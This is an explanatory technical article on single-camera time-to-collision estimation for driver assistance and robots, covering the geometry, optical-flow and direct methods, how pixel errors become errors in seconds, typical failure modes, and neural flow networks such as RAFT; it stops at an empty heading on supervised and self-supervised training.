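# Estimating time-to-collision from a single camera with neural networks and optical flow, and how far safety systems can rely on it

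## Time-to-collision and how a single camera can measure it

Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time left before an object reaches an observer if their relative motion doesn't change. It equals the distance between them divided by the speed at which that distance shrinks, so a car 40 metres ahead, with the gap closing at 10 metres per second, has a TTC of 4 seconds. Researchers usually write it as τ (tau), and many call it time-to-contact. Engineers use it in automatic emergency braking, where it helps time warnings and braking, and in robots and drones that must steer around obstacles.

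Road safety documents define time-to-collision in much the same way. *AIS-185* (2026), an Indian vehicle standard, divides the distance by the relative speed at any given instant, both measured along the direction of travel. Euro NCAP's *AEB C2C Test Protocol* (2017), a European procedure for testing emergency braking between cars, states the underlying assumption that both vehicles continue at their present speed.

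A single camera can measure time-to-collision, the ratio of an object's distance to its closing speed, even though it measures neither distance nor speed. This works because an approaching object grows in the image, and its rate of growth relative to its size depends only on the time left. However, the growth from one video frame to the next is often about a pixel, and software has to detect it in real footage with glare, vibration and other traffic. Some engineers use formulas they can write down and check, others use neural networks trained on examples, and they disagree about how far a safety system should rely on either.

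### Why distance and speed cancel

The derivation uses the simplest model of a camera, the pinhole model, in which light from each point of the scene travels in a straight line through one small hole and lands on a flat image. Similar triangles then fix the width h of an object's image:

h = f · W / Z

Here W is the object's true width, Z is its distance from the camera (vision researchers call this its depth), and f is the focal length, the distance from the hole to the image. Engineers measure f in pixels so that h is in pixels too. Halving the object's distance doubles the width of its image.

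Now let the object approach at a steady speed v. Differentiating the equation gives the rate at which the image grows:

dh/dt = f · W · v / Z²

Dividing the image width by this rate gives

h / (dh/dt) = Z / v = τ

The focal length and the true width cancel, leaving only the ratio of distance to speed, which is the TTC. *Binary TTC* (Badki, Gallo and colleagues, 2021) gives this derivation and lists as one of TTC's advantages that the camera needs no calibration.

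Images alone can give only the ratio of distance to speed, not either quantity separately. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Time to Collision Warning Chip*, a proposal for a cheap camera that would output only a TTC, explains that scaling every distance and speed in the scene by the same factor leaves the image sequence unchanged. A car twice as wide, twice as far away and approaching twice as fast produces the same pictures. It also arrives at the same time, so the ambiguity does not affect the TTC.

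A video camera delivers separate frames, so a practical estimator works from the widths h1 and h2 in two frames taken Δt seconds apart:

τ = Δt / (1 − h1/h2)

This is the TTC at the first frame, and it is exact if the closing speed is constant between the two frames. Because image width is inversely proportional to distance, h1/h2 equals the later depth divided by the earlier depth. This ratio is called the motion-in-depth, η, so the formula becomes τ = Δt / (1 − η). The object is approaching if η is below 1 and receding if η is above 1, in which case the TTC is negative.

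Suppose the car from the opening is 1.8 metres wide, and the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and records a frame every 0.1 seconds. In the first frame, the car is 40 metres away and its image is 1,000 × 1.8 / 40 = 45 pixels wide. In the second, the car is 39 metres away and its image is about 46.15 pixels wide. The ratio h1/h2 is 0.975, so the time-to-collision is 0.1 / (1 − 0.975) = 4.0 seconds. Doubling the focal length would double both widths and not change the result.

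The estimate depends on 1.15 pixels of growth, and an error of a tenth of a pixel in measuring that growth shifts the result by more than 0.3 seconds. In *Time to Contact, Focus of Expansion, Direct Motion Vision Methods, Noise Gain*, a lecture at MIT, Berthold Horn uses the example of a bus in front of a car leaving a parking lot. Finding the edges of the bus to the nearest pixel is easy, but Horn advises measuring to about a hundredth of a pixel when estimating time-to-collision this way.

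According to Visual Expert's *Rear End Collisions*, the astronomer Fred Hoyle first noted the link between image growth and arrival time in the 1957 book *The Black Cloud*, and Weinberger rediscovered it in 1971. The psychologist David Lee applied it to driving in a 1976 theory of how drivers brake. Lee considered what a driver needs to see when the car ahead suddenly slows, and argued that TTC is enough to control the braking and is probably easier for the driver to pick up than distance, speed or deceleration.

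### Optical flow, the focus of expansion and optical expansion

Software must detect a car before it can measure the car's width. Much of the software in this field starts instead with optical flow, which is the displacement of each image point from one frame to the next, usually stored as a horizontal and a vertical shift for every pixel.

When a camera moves straight ahead through a motionless scene, the flow radiates from a single image point, the focus of expansion, which marks where the camera is heading. A scene point exactly there does not move in the image, and every other point moves outward. In the lecture notes *6.801/6.866*, Horn, Sander and Yoshitake (2020) derive the speed of this outward motion from the pinhole equations. This gives another formula for TTC, a point's distance from the focus of expansion divided by its outward speed. If the focus of expansion is in the middle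 of the example car, the car's right edge starts 22.5 pixels away from it and moves outward at about 5.6 pixels per second, which gives 4 seconds again.

The size of the flow alone is a poor guide to danger. Suppose that the example car is parked and only the camera is moving. A road sign at the same depth, 200 pixels from the focus of expansion, then moves across the image at 50 pixels per second, nearly nine times as fast as the edge of the car, yet both have the same TTC. The formula corrects for this, but it requires the location of the focus of expansion. As Badki and colleagues point out, each independently moving object has its own focus of expansion, so the calculation needs many of them on a busy street. Camera rotation is another difficulty, because pitch and yaw move the image in ways that can mimic forward expansion. *Time-to-Collision Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance Using Pretrained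 Vision Models for Robots* (2026) identifies this as a problem for agile robots.

Optical expansion, written s, is the factor by which a small patch of the image grows between two frames. Its value doesn't depend on the point from which the growth is measured, so there is no need to find the focus of expansion. In the example, s is 46.15 / 45, or about 1.026. Yang and Ramanan, in *Upgrading Optical Flow to 3D Scene Flow through Optical Expansion*, illustrate the difference between flow and expansion with two frames of a flying hawk. The flow field shows little of the bird's motion in depth, while a map of expansion clearly shows it approaching.

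Yang and Ramanan also show that s = 1/η, so that τ = Δt / (1 − 1/s), provided that the object is shallow compared with its distance from the camera and does not rotate relative to the camera. Vehicles in traffic often do rotate relative to the camera. When a car begins to turn at a junction, for example, more of its side becomes visible, so its image widens even if the car has come no nearer.

### How other sensors obtain the same number

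Radar, LiDAR and stereo cameras all provide TTC by dividing distance by closing speed. Radar gets the distance by timing a radio echo, and the closing speed from the change in the echo's frequency. LiDAR times reflected laser light, and most units get speed by comparing distances from successive scans. A stereo pair of cameras gets distance from the shift of an object between the left and right views. In *A Hardware-Friendly Optical Flow-Based Time-to-Collision Estimation Algorithm*, Shi, Dong and colleagues (2019) see the main advantage of a single camera as not needing the distance, which makes a low-cost sensor feasible.

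Measuring distance directly with LiDAR or stereo cameras has drawbacks besides price. Badki and colleagues note that LiDAR is accurate but measures distance only at scattered points, and that a stereo pair's calibration drifts over time. Yang and Ramanan add that both work poorly for distant objects, stereo because its two cameras sit close together and LiDAR because few of its readings land on a distant target. Even so, metric distance is valuable to a safety system, and researchers mostly score single-camera estimates against reference values from these same sensors.

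### White-box estimators and neural networks

In a white-box estimator, every step from the pixels to the final number is a stated formula or rule that an engineer can check. One example is a program that finds the left and right edges of a car by a written rule, subtracts their positions and applies the two-frame formula. If it reports 6 seconds when the true value is 4, someone can go through the steps and find the edge it misplaced. Horn describes this quality when demonstrating a geometric TTC program to students, saying that "we can understand its limitations" and calculate its error, and contrasts the program with elaborate systems that contain hidden code.

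A neural network is a long calculation containing a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training program sets them by repeatedly feeding the network examples with known answers, comparing its output with those answers, and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. The trained network can cope with blur and clutter that defeat a hand-written rule, but people can't read its weights as a chain of reasons. The network in *MobileNeTTT* (Boretti, Bich and colleagues, 2026), designed to be light for use on small robots, has 1.95 million parameters.

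Many systems combine a neural network with a geometric formula. A geometry-structured network learns an intermediate quantity, such as the size ratio between two frames, and a fixed formula converts it into a TTC. *Time-to-Collision Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance Using Pretrained Vision Models for Robots* describes a robot system that works this way. A pretrained network estimates the depth of image points in metres, and the system divides each depth by the speed of approach. The paper describes the result as retaining the interpretability of geometric methods. That is fair for the division, which an engineer can check by hand, but the depths come from a network, and any error in them carries through to the TTC.

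### What the number leaves out

The Z in the derivation is distance along the camera's axis, so τ is the time until the object crosses the camera's plane, the imaginary flat surface through the camera at right angles to that axis. An oncoming car in the other lane or a lamp post on the pavement can cross that plane without a collision, so even a perfect TTC does not predict that anything will collide. Boretti and colleagues use the name time-to-transit for a closely related quantity, the time until a vehicle on a straight path draws level with a feature, and that name better describes what a camera measures.

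To predict whether an object will hit or pass, a system also needs the direction of the relative motion, which the focus of expansion supplies. In one of Horn's demonstrations, the camera closes on a large mining truck, and a red circle marks the estimated focus of expansion on one of the truck's wheels, where the camera will hit. A car needs a wider margin because an object can miss the camera by half a metre and still strike the bodywork. The front bumper also makes contact before the camera's TTC runs out, by 0.2 seconds if the camera sits 2 metres behind the bumper and the gap is closing at 10 metres per second. Correcting for that requires the closing speed in metres per second, which the images alone do not provide.

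TTC's assumption of constant velocity is the more dangerous simplification. If two cars are travelling at the same speed, 20 metres apart, the gap is not closing, the image of the lead car is not growing, and the TTC is infinite. When the lead car starts braking at 6 metres per second squared, the relative speed is still zero and the TTC is still infinite, but if the driver behind does nothing, the cars collide in about 2.6 seconds (assuming both were doing more than about 56 km/h, so that the lead car is still moving at impact). One second into the braking, the gap is 17 metres and the closing speed is 6 metres per second, which gives a TTC of 2.8 seconds when only 1.6 seconds remain. Lee (1972), in *Theory of visual information available for vehicle control*, had already concluded that the danger of hitting a lead vehicle rises with how hard it brakes, and that drivers needed a signal warning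 them when they had to brake themselves.

When the car behind is the one braking, TTC instead underestimates the time to contact. A driver doing 10 metres per second, 20 metres from a stationary car, must slow at 2.5 metres per second squared to stop exactly at its bumper. The TTC at the start is 2 seconds, but the stop takes 4. Lee's theory makes use of this difference. At constant speed, TTC falls by one second every second. Under braking it falls more slowly, and when the braking is just enough, it falls by exactly half a second every second, as *Mechanisms of Visuomotor Interception* sets out. If it falls faster than that, the car will hit unless the driver brakes harder, and if it falls more slowly, the car will stop short. A driver or a braking system could therefore judge from a series of TTC values whether the present braking is hard enough, without knowing the distance or the speed.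 The rate at which TTC changes is harder for a camera to measure than a single TTC, because it is a difference between estimates that each rest on about a pixel of growth in the image.

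## Geometric estimators and the errors theory predicts

White-box estimators all measure the fractional growth rate of an approaching object's image, 1/τ, and take its reciprocal. They measure this rate from single points, a whole field of optical flow, raw brightness values, or the outline of a vehicle. This choice determines which assumptions about the scene they need and whether the software can detect when one is false.

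### Points moving away from the focus of expansion

The simplest estimator divides a point's distance from the focus of expansion by its outward speed. *Calculating Time-to-Contact Using Real-Time Quantized Optical Flow* (Camus, 1995) describes one built for a small robot at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The program shrinks each frame to 64 by 64 pixels. For every pixel, it searches each of the previous ten frames for the best match to the surrounding 7-by-7-pixel patch, one pixel away. A one-pixel shift over five frames is a speed of a fifth of a pixel per frame, so the program can report only a few speeds, in eight directions.

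These measurements are very coarse, so the program averages them. It finds the focus of expansion from the average direction of all the flow vectors, then averages the flow around circles centred on that point. If the object is flat and faces the camera, every point on a circle should move outward at the same speed. Each circle gives its own TTC, and the program combines these estimates, then averages over the last eight frames.

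Camus drove the robot at about 5 centimetres per second towards a chair draped with a sweatshirt, which it touched between frames 141 and 142. Over the last 100 frames, the predicted moment of contact averaged frame 140.86, with a standard deviation of 0.91 frames, or about a fifth of a second. That is very good for such crude flow, but the slow, straight approach made the task easier, and the program assumes a flat object that fills the view.

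Streets contain many objects moving in different directions. Schaub and Burschka (2013), in *Spatio-Temporal Prediction of Collision Candidates for Static and Dynamic Objects*, track distinctive points, subtract the motion caused by camera rotation, and group the points whose flow vectors radiate from a common centre. Each group then has its own focus of expansion. If a point's distance from that centre grows from a to b between two frames, then

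τ = Δt · b / (b − a)

This is the two-frame width formula with distance from the focus of expansion in place of width. The object is on a collision course with the camera if the focus lies inside the object's outline, and will pass otherwise.

### Divergence and affine fits

An estimator can avoid locating the focus of expansion by measuring how the flow changes across a patch. Let u and v be the horizontal and vertical flow at image position (x, y). For a flat surface that faces the camera,

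u = u₀ + x/τ and v = v₀ + y/τ

where u₀ and v₀ are constants produced by sideways and vertical motion. Differentiating removes the constants. The sum of the two remaining slopes is the divergence of the flow:

∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y = 2/τ

The TTC is therefore 2 divided by the divergence. For a car 4 seconds away, each slope is 0.25 per second, so the divergence is 0.5 per second and the TTC is 2 / 0.5 = 4 seconds.

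Shi and colleagues compute the slopes at each pixel from the flow at its four neighbours. Subtracting neighbouring values amplifies noise, so they smooth the divergence over a 41-by-41-pixel window before dividing. The root-mean-square error was 0.21 seconds on three synthetic sequences and 0.365 seconds on a real one, in which a camera moved steadily towards a stationary obstacle. Only the last part of this system is white-box, because its flow comes from Random Forests, a machine-learning method that averages the outputs of many decision trees.

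An affine fit uses the whole patch at once. It finds the six numbers that best describe the flow as a sloping plane in each direction:

u = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y and v = b₀ + b₁x + b₂y

The divergence is a₁ + b₂. The other numbers provide a check, because a surface that faces the camera and moves straight toward it should expand equally in both directions, with a₁ equal to b₂. If they differ, the surface is probably slanted or turning. Slant matters because a camera moving sideways past a slanted wall records some expansion even if it is getting no closer along its axis. *Time-to-contact to curved surfaces* adds that analyses based on divergence apply only to fixed features on flat surfaces. The visible edge of a round pillar isn't a fixed feature, because different parts of the surface form it as the camera moves.

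Treating flow as constant between two frames also causes error, because flow speeds up as an object approaches. The edge of the example car, 22.5 pixels from the focus of expansion, would move 5.6 pixels in one second at its initial speed, but it moves 7.5. Li, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Event-Aided Time-to-Collision Estimation for Autonomous Driving*, correct for this with an affine model that changes over time. They fit it to the output of an event camera, whose pixels each report brightness changes as they happen, to estimate TTC between the frames of an ordinary camera. Their method still needs a separate way to identify the vehicle ahead.

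### The direct method

In 2007, Horn, Fang and Masaki published a method that skips optical flow altogether. Honda's *Time-to-contact estimation device and method for estimating time to contact*, a patent, sets out the steps. The method assumes that a point on an object keeps the same brightness as its image moves. Let Ex and Ey be the rates at which brightness changes across the image, horizontally and vertically, and let Et be the rate at which it changes over time at a fixed pixel. The assumption then gives

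u·Ex + v·Ey + Et = 0

If the camera is heading straight for a flat surface that faces it, u = x/τ and v = y/τ, with x and y measured from the image centre. Substituting these gives

G/τ + Et = 0, where G = x·Ex + y·Ey

Suppose a pixel lies 100 pixels to the right of the centre, on a patch that gets brighter to the right by 2 grey levels per pixel, so G is 100 × 2 = 200. If the pixel darkens by 50 grey levels per second as the expanding image carries darker parts of the patch outward over it, then 1/τ is 50/200 and the TTC is 4 seconds.

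One pixel is far too noisy to rely on, so the method finds the single value of τ that best fits all of them by least squares:

1/τ = −Σ(G·Et) / Σ(G²)

The program makes one pass through the image, keeps two running totals and divides one by the other. It doesn't search for anything or detect edges or corners, and the patent suggests building the circuit into the image sensor.

More general cases have more unknowns. Sideways motion adds two, and the program can still solve for all three directly. A tilted surface also adds two. If the surface is tilted and the camera is moving in an arbitrary direction, the program alternates between solving for the tilt and solving for the direction, holding the other fixed each time. Horn, Fang and Masaki (2009) later proposed a hierarchical way of combining estimates for these cases.

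Real surfaces are rarely flat, but Horn, Sander and Yoshitake (2020) report in *Machine Vision, Lecture 4* that modeling them as planes works better in practice than using a more flexible curved model, because the curved model has more unknowns and its solution is more sensitive to error. They also note that the method breaks down at very close range. Running it on a coarser copy of the image helps, and storing a full set of such copies, each half the width and height of the last, takes a third more memory than storing the original alone.

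The choice of image region causes more trouble. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, a small patch measures motion along the camera's axis poorly, while a large one is likely to include more than one object. Alenya, Nègre and Crowley (2009), in *A Comparison of Three Methods for Measure of Time to Contact*, drove a small vehicle towards a parked car and found that the direct method overestimated TTC because the average included distant background. The overestimate persisted when they used only the middle quarter of the image. However, they had no exact reference. They took the slope of the true TTC line from the vehicle's speed and adjusted its height by hand, so their results are weak evidence about the size of a constant offset. The bias is in the direction the theory predicts, and it is dangerous because overestimating TTC delays braking.

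### Tracking the size of a vehicle

Software that can find the vehicle ahead can measure that vehicle's growth in the image without including the background. Dagan, Mano and colleagues (2004) did this in an early warning system for highways, described in *Forward collision warning with a single camera*. Their algorithm computes TTC, and whether the vehicle is on a possible collision course, directly from the vehicle's size and position in the image. Three of the same team had already worked out limits on how accurately one camera can measure distance and closing speed, in *Vision-based ACC with a single camera* (Stein, Mano and Shashua, 2003), a paper on adaptive cruise control (ACC).

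Current systems often use a neural network to find the vehicle and geometry for the rest of the estimate. *Beyond Time to Collision* (Soica, 2026) uses a network called YOLO to draw a rectangular box around the vehicle in each dashcam frame. These boxes jitter, change shape and sometimes disappear, so the program smooths them with a Kalman filter. The filter stores the box's position and size and the rate at which each is changing. It uses these to predict the next box, then takes a value between the prediction and the box the network draws. The higher the assumed noise in the network's boxes, the closer this value is to the prediction.

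Soica's program then converts box size to distance, using vehicle dimensions supplied by the user, and divides the distance by the closing speed. A constant error in the assumed size cancels in this division, so the program keeps the main attraction of single-camera TTC, which is that nobody needs to know the object's true size. If the program assumes that the vehicle is 10% wider than it is, the distance and the closing speed both come out 10% too high, and the TTC is unaffected.

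*Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (Reddy and Liu, 2026) estimates distance from the characters on US licence plates, whose height is regulated by each state and ranges from 63 to 72 millimetres. The program finds the plate, identifies the state, looks up the character height H and measures the height h of the characters in pixels. The distance is then f · H / h, where f is the focal length in pixels. A Kalman filter turns successive distances into a closing speed and a TTC. The geometry can be inspected, although the program uses neural networks to read the plate and, as a secondary check, to estimate depth.

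Reddy and Liu calculate that the percentage error in distance equals the percentage error in character height. At 10 metres, characters are about 26 pixels tall in their camera's image, so an error of half a pixel changes the distance by 1.9%. Assuming the wrong state for a licence plate can add an error of up to about 12%. This is serious for distance but cancels out of the TTC as long as the program keeps assuming the same wrong state. If the assumed state changes between frames, the distance estimate jumps and the filter may treat the jump as motion.

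Plate characters are a good reference for distance but a poor one for growth because they are small. At 40 metres, they would be about 6.5 pixels tall in the same camera, and a half-pixel error would be nearly 8% of their height. The image of a car closing at 10 metres per second grows by only 2.6% in a tenth of a second at that range, so a TTC from two such frames would be useless, and a usable estimate depends entirely on the filter. The published tests don't establish how accurate the TTC is. In a companion paper, *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography*, Reddy and Liu (2026) reported a mean error of 2.3% at 10 metres, but for distance rather than TTC.

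### How pixel errors become errors in seconds

Let r be the size ratio h1/h2, so that τ = Δt / (1 − r). Differentiating with respect to r gives Δt / (1 − r)², and because 1 − r equals Δt/τ, a small error δr in the ratio produces an error in TTC of

δτ ≈ (τ²/Δt) × δr

Horn calls the relationship between a measurement error and the resulting error in an estimate "noise gain." Here the gain is τ²/Δt. For the example car, 4 seconds away with frames 0.1 seconds apart, it is 160 seconds per unit of r.

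The car's image grows from 45 to 46.15 pixels. If the software measures the second width a quarter of a pixel too large, at 46.40, the ratio falls from 0.975 to about 0.970. For this error of 0.0053 in the ratio, the law predicts a TTC error of about 0.85 seconds. The exact formula gives a TTC of 3.3 seconds, or 5.1 seconds if the second width is measured a quarter of a pixel too small. The errors are unequal because the formula divides by the small number 1 − r, and decreasing a small divisor changes the result more than increasing it by the same amount.

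In practice, the error in seconds grows roughly with the cube of the TTC rather than the square. At a given closing speed, a car with twice the TTC is twice as far away, so its image is half as wide and the same pixel error is twice as large a fraction of that width. For a given TTC, the error also grows in proportion to the closing speed. The table applies the same quarter-pixel error to a car 1.8 metres wide, with the same camera and frames 0.1 seconds apart.

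| Closing speed | True TTC | Width in first frame | Growth | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 2 s | 90 pixels | 4.74 pixels | 1.9 to 2.1 s |
| 10 m/s | 4 s | 45 pixels | 1.15 pixels | 3.3 to 5.1 s |
| 10 m/s | 6 s | 30 pixels | 0.51 pixels | 4.1 to 11.7 s |
| 30 m/s | 4 s | 15 pixels | 0.38 pixels | 2.5 to 11.2 s |

The last row shows a car travelling at 108 km/h towards a stationary one. The driver badly needs an early warning in this case, but a two-frame estimate can hardly provide one. Alenya and colleagues found the same pattern when they added random errors to the positions of tracked points in a simulation. The estimates were poor at long range and improved as the camera got closer, so the researchers warned that TTC would fail at high approach speeds.

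Flow, divergence and the direct method follow the same law, because they also measure 1/τ and then invert it. They can use hundreds or thousands of pixels, which reduces random errors that differ from pixel to pixel but not errors that all the pixels share, such as those caused by camera rotation.

A longer gap between frames reduces the noise. With frames half a second apart, the example car grows by 6.4 pixels instead of 1.15, and the same quarter-pixel error gives a TTC between 3.9 and 4.1 seconds. Schaub and Burschka compared every sixth frame in a clip of a crash at a junction to get longer flow vectors.

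Comparing frames further apart makes the estimate lag behind the true TTC. In the earlier example of a lead car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared, 20 metres ahead of a car at the same speed, the gap half a second into the braking is 19.25 metres, the closing speed is 3 metres per second, and the TTC is 6.4 seconds. Even with perfect measurements, an estimator that compares the current frame with one from 0.1 seconds ago would give 7.1 seconds, and one that looks back half a second would give 12.8 seconds, because it averages over the whole period in which the closing speed rose from zero.

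Averaging several short-gap estimates doesn't avoid this trade-off. Multiplying the growth factors from five successive pairs of frames cancels every width except the first and last, so the result is the same as from one long gap. Fitting a smooth curve to all the widths does better, because the middle widths then help reduce the noise. A Kalman filter does something similar, but it responds late to sudden changes. Alenya and colleagues used a simpler filter that gradually discounts old measurements, and found that it steadied the TTC but introduced a lag visible near the end of the approach.

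They also point out that dividing one noisy quantity by another produces occasional extreme values, so they summarised their simulated results with medians. Another remedy is to average the growth rate 1/τ, whose errors are roughly symmetrical, and then invert the average.

### Failures that the geometry predicts

Boretti and colleagues warn that even modest camera rotation can significantly distort the estimate. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, turning the camera sideways at one degree per second shifts the middle of the image by about 17 pixels per second, while the approach moves the edge of the example car at only 5.6 pixels per second. Dividing distance from the focus of expansion by flow would then give a TTC of about 1 second at one edge of the car and a negative TTC at the other. Measuring only while the camera isn't rotating avoids the problem, but a robot then gets no new estimates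 while it turns.

Camera rotation affects divergence and box width much less, because it moves both edges of the car in nearly the same way, but it still causes errors away from the image centre. If the camera turns at six degrees per second, a divergence-based TTC of 4 seconds for a car 200 pixels off-centre becomes about 3.6 or 4.6 seconds, depending on the direction of the turn.

Software can correct for rotation if it knows how fast the camera is turning, either from a gyroscope or from the images. The flow from rotation doesn't depend on distance, so a program can subtract it at every point, as *OWL* (2026) explains. The program can also check the result, because the remaining flow from stationary objects should radiate from a single point. This check needs plenty of points spread across the image. Schaub and Burschka need at least eight points to calculate an individual object's rotation,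 and ignore it if they have fewer.

**Points close to the focus of expansion barely move**, and an object on a collision course is usually centred there. When flow was too slow to measure, Camus's program could round it up to the slowest speed on its list, which made the TTC too short. Flow faster than one pixel per frame made the TTC too long. Camus therefore set lower and upper limits on the average flow around each circle and discarded any circle outside them. An estimator can easily detect this failure by checking how small its measured flow is, but rejecting the measurement leaves it with no TTC for the most important part of the image.

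**Untextured surfaces.** A blank wall looks the same after it has moved, so there is nothing to match. A straight edge is only slightly better, because a small window reveals motion across the edge but not along it. Programs can detect both problems. Shi and colleagues mark a pixel as invalid if its neighbourhood contains too little visible motion. In the direct method, the equations no longer have a unique solution, which a program can test for by calculating a determinant. A system must not treat a missing estimate as a clear road, because obstacles can also lack texture. *Predict Vehicle Collision by TTC from Motion Using Single Video Camera* (Kilicarslan and Zheng, 2019) gives an unpainted barrier as an example of a surface with few features.

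**Changing light.** Reflections slide across a car's bodywork as the camera moves, and shadows pass over it. Both violate the assumption of constant brightness, and this affects the direct method most. Honda's patent suggests leaving out areas with bright reflections. Kilicarslan and Zheng average a horizontal strip of each frame into a single line of pixels and stack these lines over time, so that a vehicle leaves a continuous trace. A sudden change of light produces an edge at right angles to the time axis, which no real object would leave, so the program removes it. A reflection that drifts smoothly is harder to detect because it can look like motion.

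**Independently moving objects.** Software that assumes one focus of expansion for the whole scene will get the wrong TTC for anything that moves independently. *Time to Contact Estimation*, a demonstration by the Greek research institute FORTH, marks areas without flow in red on its map to show that they have no estimate. But it gives a false TTC, without flagging it, for a white block moving on its own in the middle of the scene.

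Schaub and Burschka group the flow by its centre, which detects most such objects. This method can miss an obstacle moving in the same direction as the camera, such as a slow car in the same lane, because the obstacle has the same focus of expansion as the background and differs only in the length of its flow vectors. The TTC formula still works for that car, because it depends only on relative motion, but the program may fail to separate the car from the road around it and average the two.

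**Objects that turn or change shape.** Suppose a car 4.5 metres long is about 40 metres away, at an angle of 10 degrees to the camera and turning by another 10 degrees per second. Its centre is getting no closer, but its image widens by 2.8% in a tenth of a second, so an estimator based on width alone would predict a collision in 3.7 seconds. Pedestrians cause a similar error because the box around a walking person widens and narrows with every step.

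Height provides a check in both cases, because an object that is really approaching grows in both directions. An affine fit makes the same comparison across a whole patch. In tests by Alenya and colleagues, a method that fitted an affine model to the outline of the car's window was the most accurate of the three when the car was seen from behind or from the side, but it couldn't track the outline at all when the car was at an oblique angle. Software can at least recognise that it has lost track. A car that gradually disappears behind another vehicle is harder to deal with, because the visible part may shrink smoothly enough for a Kalman filter to accept it, and the car then seems to be approaching more slowly than it is.

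## Networks that compute time-to-collision from optical flow

One family of TTC estimators uses neural networks to measure image motion, which they now do far more reliably than hand-written matching rules. A flow network estimates how each pixel has moved, and later steps calculate how much each patch of the image has grown. The flow networks come from general computer vision, where researchers have put much of their effort into tracking large, fast movements. A car 4 seconds from collision hardly moves in the image, so better flow estimates do not automatically produce better TTC estimates.

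### How a flow network works

Many modern flow networks adapt a design that Teed and Deng introduced in *RAFT* (2020). RAFT first computes 256 numbers, called features, for every 8-by-8-pixel block of each frame. It does this with a convolutional network, which passes small learned filters over the image. Training adjusts the filters so that the same part of a car has similar features in both frames.

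RAFT then builds a table of similarities between every block in the first frame and every block in the second. It compares two blocks by multiplying their features number by number and adding up the products, which gives a large total if the features are alike. A frame of 1,240 by 376 pixels contains 155 × 47 = 7,285 blocks, so the table has about 53 million entries. RAFT also keeps coarser versions of the table, which average neighbouring blocks of the second frame. These let it search a wide area without losing fine detail.

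RAFT starts with zero flow everywhere and refines it repeatedly. For each block, a small network uses the similarities around the currently estimated match to compute a correction to the flow. It repeats this step many times with the same weights. On KITTI, a set of real driving scenes, Teed and Deng found that the average error fell from 15.3 pixels after one correction to 6.0 after eight and 5.0 after 32, but only to 4.9 after 200. Giving each correction its own weights made the results worse, even though the network then had nearly seven times as many parameters.

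At this point RAFT has one flow vector per block. It then calculates each pixel's flow as a weighted average of the nine nearest block vectors, using weights that the network also predicts. The blocks form a coarse grid for measuring TTC. The example car, 4 seconds away and 45 pixels wide, spans fewer than six blocks, and its TTC depends entirely on the difference in flow between neighbouring blocks, which is only about a fifth of a pixel over a tenth of a second.

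### Why most training data is synthetic

To train a flow network, researchers need pairs of frames for which they know the true motion of every pixel, and no ordinary sensor records this. According to *GenOpticalFlow* (2026), collecting this data in the real world takes synchronised stereo cameras or LiDAR, precise calibration and extensive processing afterwards. People can label points by hand, but *On the Real-World Generalisability of Optical Flow Models* (Reijalt, Gielisse and colleagues, 2026) notes that labelling even a few dozen points in a few seconds of video takes several hours. KITTI's creators calculated the flow of stationary objects from LiDAR and fitted 3D computer models to the moving cars. Its 2015 edition has only 200 labelled pairs for training. A computer graphics program, by contrast, can output the exact motion of every pixel in as many scenes as researchers want.

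Teed and Deng therefore began training on FlyingChairs, in which pictures of chairs slide over photographs, and FlyingThings3D, in which everyday objects fly through space. After this training alone, RAFT got 17.4% of the pixels wrong on KITTI's training scenes, where a pixel counts as wrong if its estimated flow is off by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5% of the true flow. After further training on more realistic data, including KITTI, it got 5.1% wrong on KITTI's test scenes. Training on labelled footage that resembles the test scenes greatly reduces errors, but a developer cannot collect such footage for every road, camera and kind of weather.

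Reijalt and colleagues used 8,204 pairs of real frames to check whether benchmark scores predict accuracy on real video. Across all the networks they tested, lower errors on KITTI and on two animated films, Sintel and Spring, generally went with lower errors on real video. But among networks that beat RAFT on those benchmarks, further benchmark improvement did not increase accuracy on real video, and sometimes accuracy fell. Training on more synthetic data did not reliably help either. *SciFlow* (2026) describes one response, which is to adapt a network to real video without labels.

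The same researchers found that the networks best at large movements tended to do worse in still scenes with changing light. A small version of the SEA-RAFT network estimated motion when only the lighting had changed, although it was about as accurate on KITTI as a network that did not make this mistake. This is worrying for TTC because a distant car on a collision course also barely moves in the image. KITTI does not measure how much this matters, since it counts any vector within 3 pixels of the truth as correct, and the example car grows by only 1.15 pixels.

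### How Yang and Ramanan get from flow to TTC

Yang and Ramanan computed optical flow with an existing network and kept its weights fixed during further training. Everything they added works on that network's output.

A fixed calculation comes first. For each pixel, it takes the surrounding 3-by-3 patch and uses the flow to find where each of the nine pixels went. It then makes an affine fit, finding the matrix A that best maps the pixels' positions relative to the centre in the first frame, x − x_c, onto their relative positions in the second, x′ − x′_c:

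x′ − x′_c = A · (x − x_c)

The determinant of A is the factor by which the patch's area has grown, so its square root is the optical expansion:

s = √|det A|

A stretches a patch on the example car by a factor of 1.0256 in both directions. The determinant is 1.052, its square root is 1.0256, and the TTC is 0.1 / (1 − 1/1.0256) = 4 seconds. If a patch only rotates or leans sideways in the image, its area stays the same and s remains 1. The calculation also works near the focus of expansion, where pixels barely move but patches still grow.

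This calculation is sensitive to flow errors because a 3-by-3 patch is so small. On the example car, the flow at the left and right edges of the patch differs by only 0.05 pixels. If each flow vector had an independent random error of 0.1 pixels, the typical error in s would be about 0.03, which is more than the growth. Errors in neighbouring vectors are usually similar, which reduces their effect on s, but the raw result still needs cleaning up.

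An expansion network does this using the raw expansion, image features, and the fitting error, which measures how far the nine pixels depart from the best-fitting matrix. The fitting error is high, for example, where a patch straddles the edge of a car, because some of its pixels move with the car and others with the road. The network can learn to rely on the raw expansion where the fit is good and more on the rest of the image where it is poor.

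A motion-in-depth network then corrects for perspective and rotation, which the relation η = 1/s does not account for. In the earlier example of a car turning at 10 degrees per second, a patch on the car's side stretches horizontally by nearly 10% in a tenth of a second, while its height stays the same. This gives an expansion of about 1.048 and a TTC of 2.2 seconds, even though the car is hardly getting closer. The network learns from examples to predict the difference between expansion and true motion-in-depth, and the formula τ = Δt / (1 − η) gives the TTC.

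The whole system takes 200 milliseconds to process a pair of KITTI frames. It spends nearly all of that time computing optical flow, while the expansion and motion-in-depth networks together take 15 milliseconds.

### Supervised and self-supervised training

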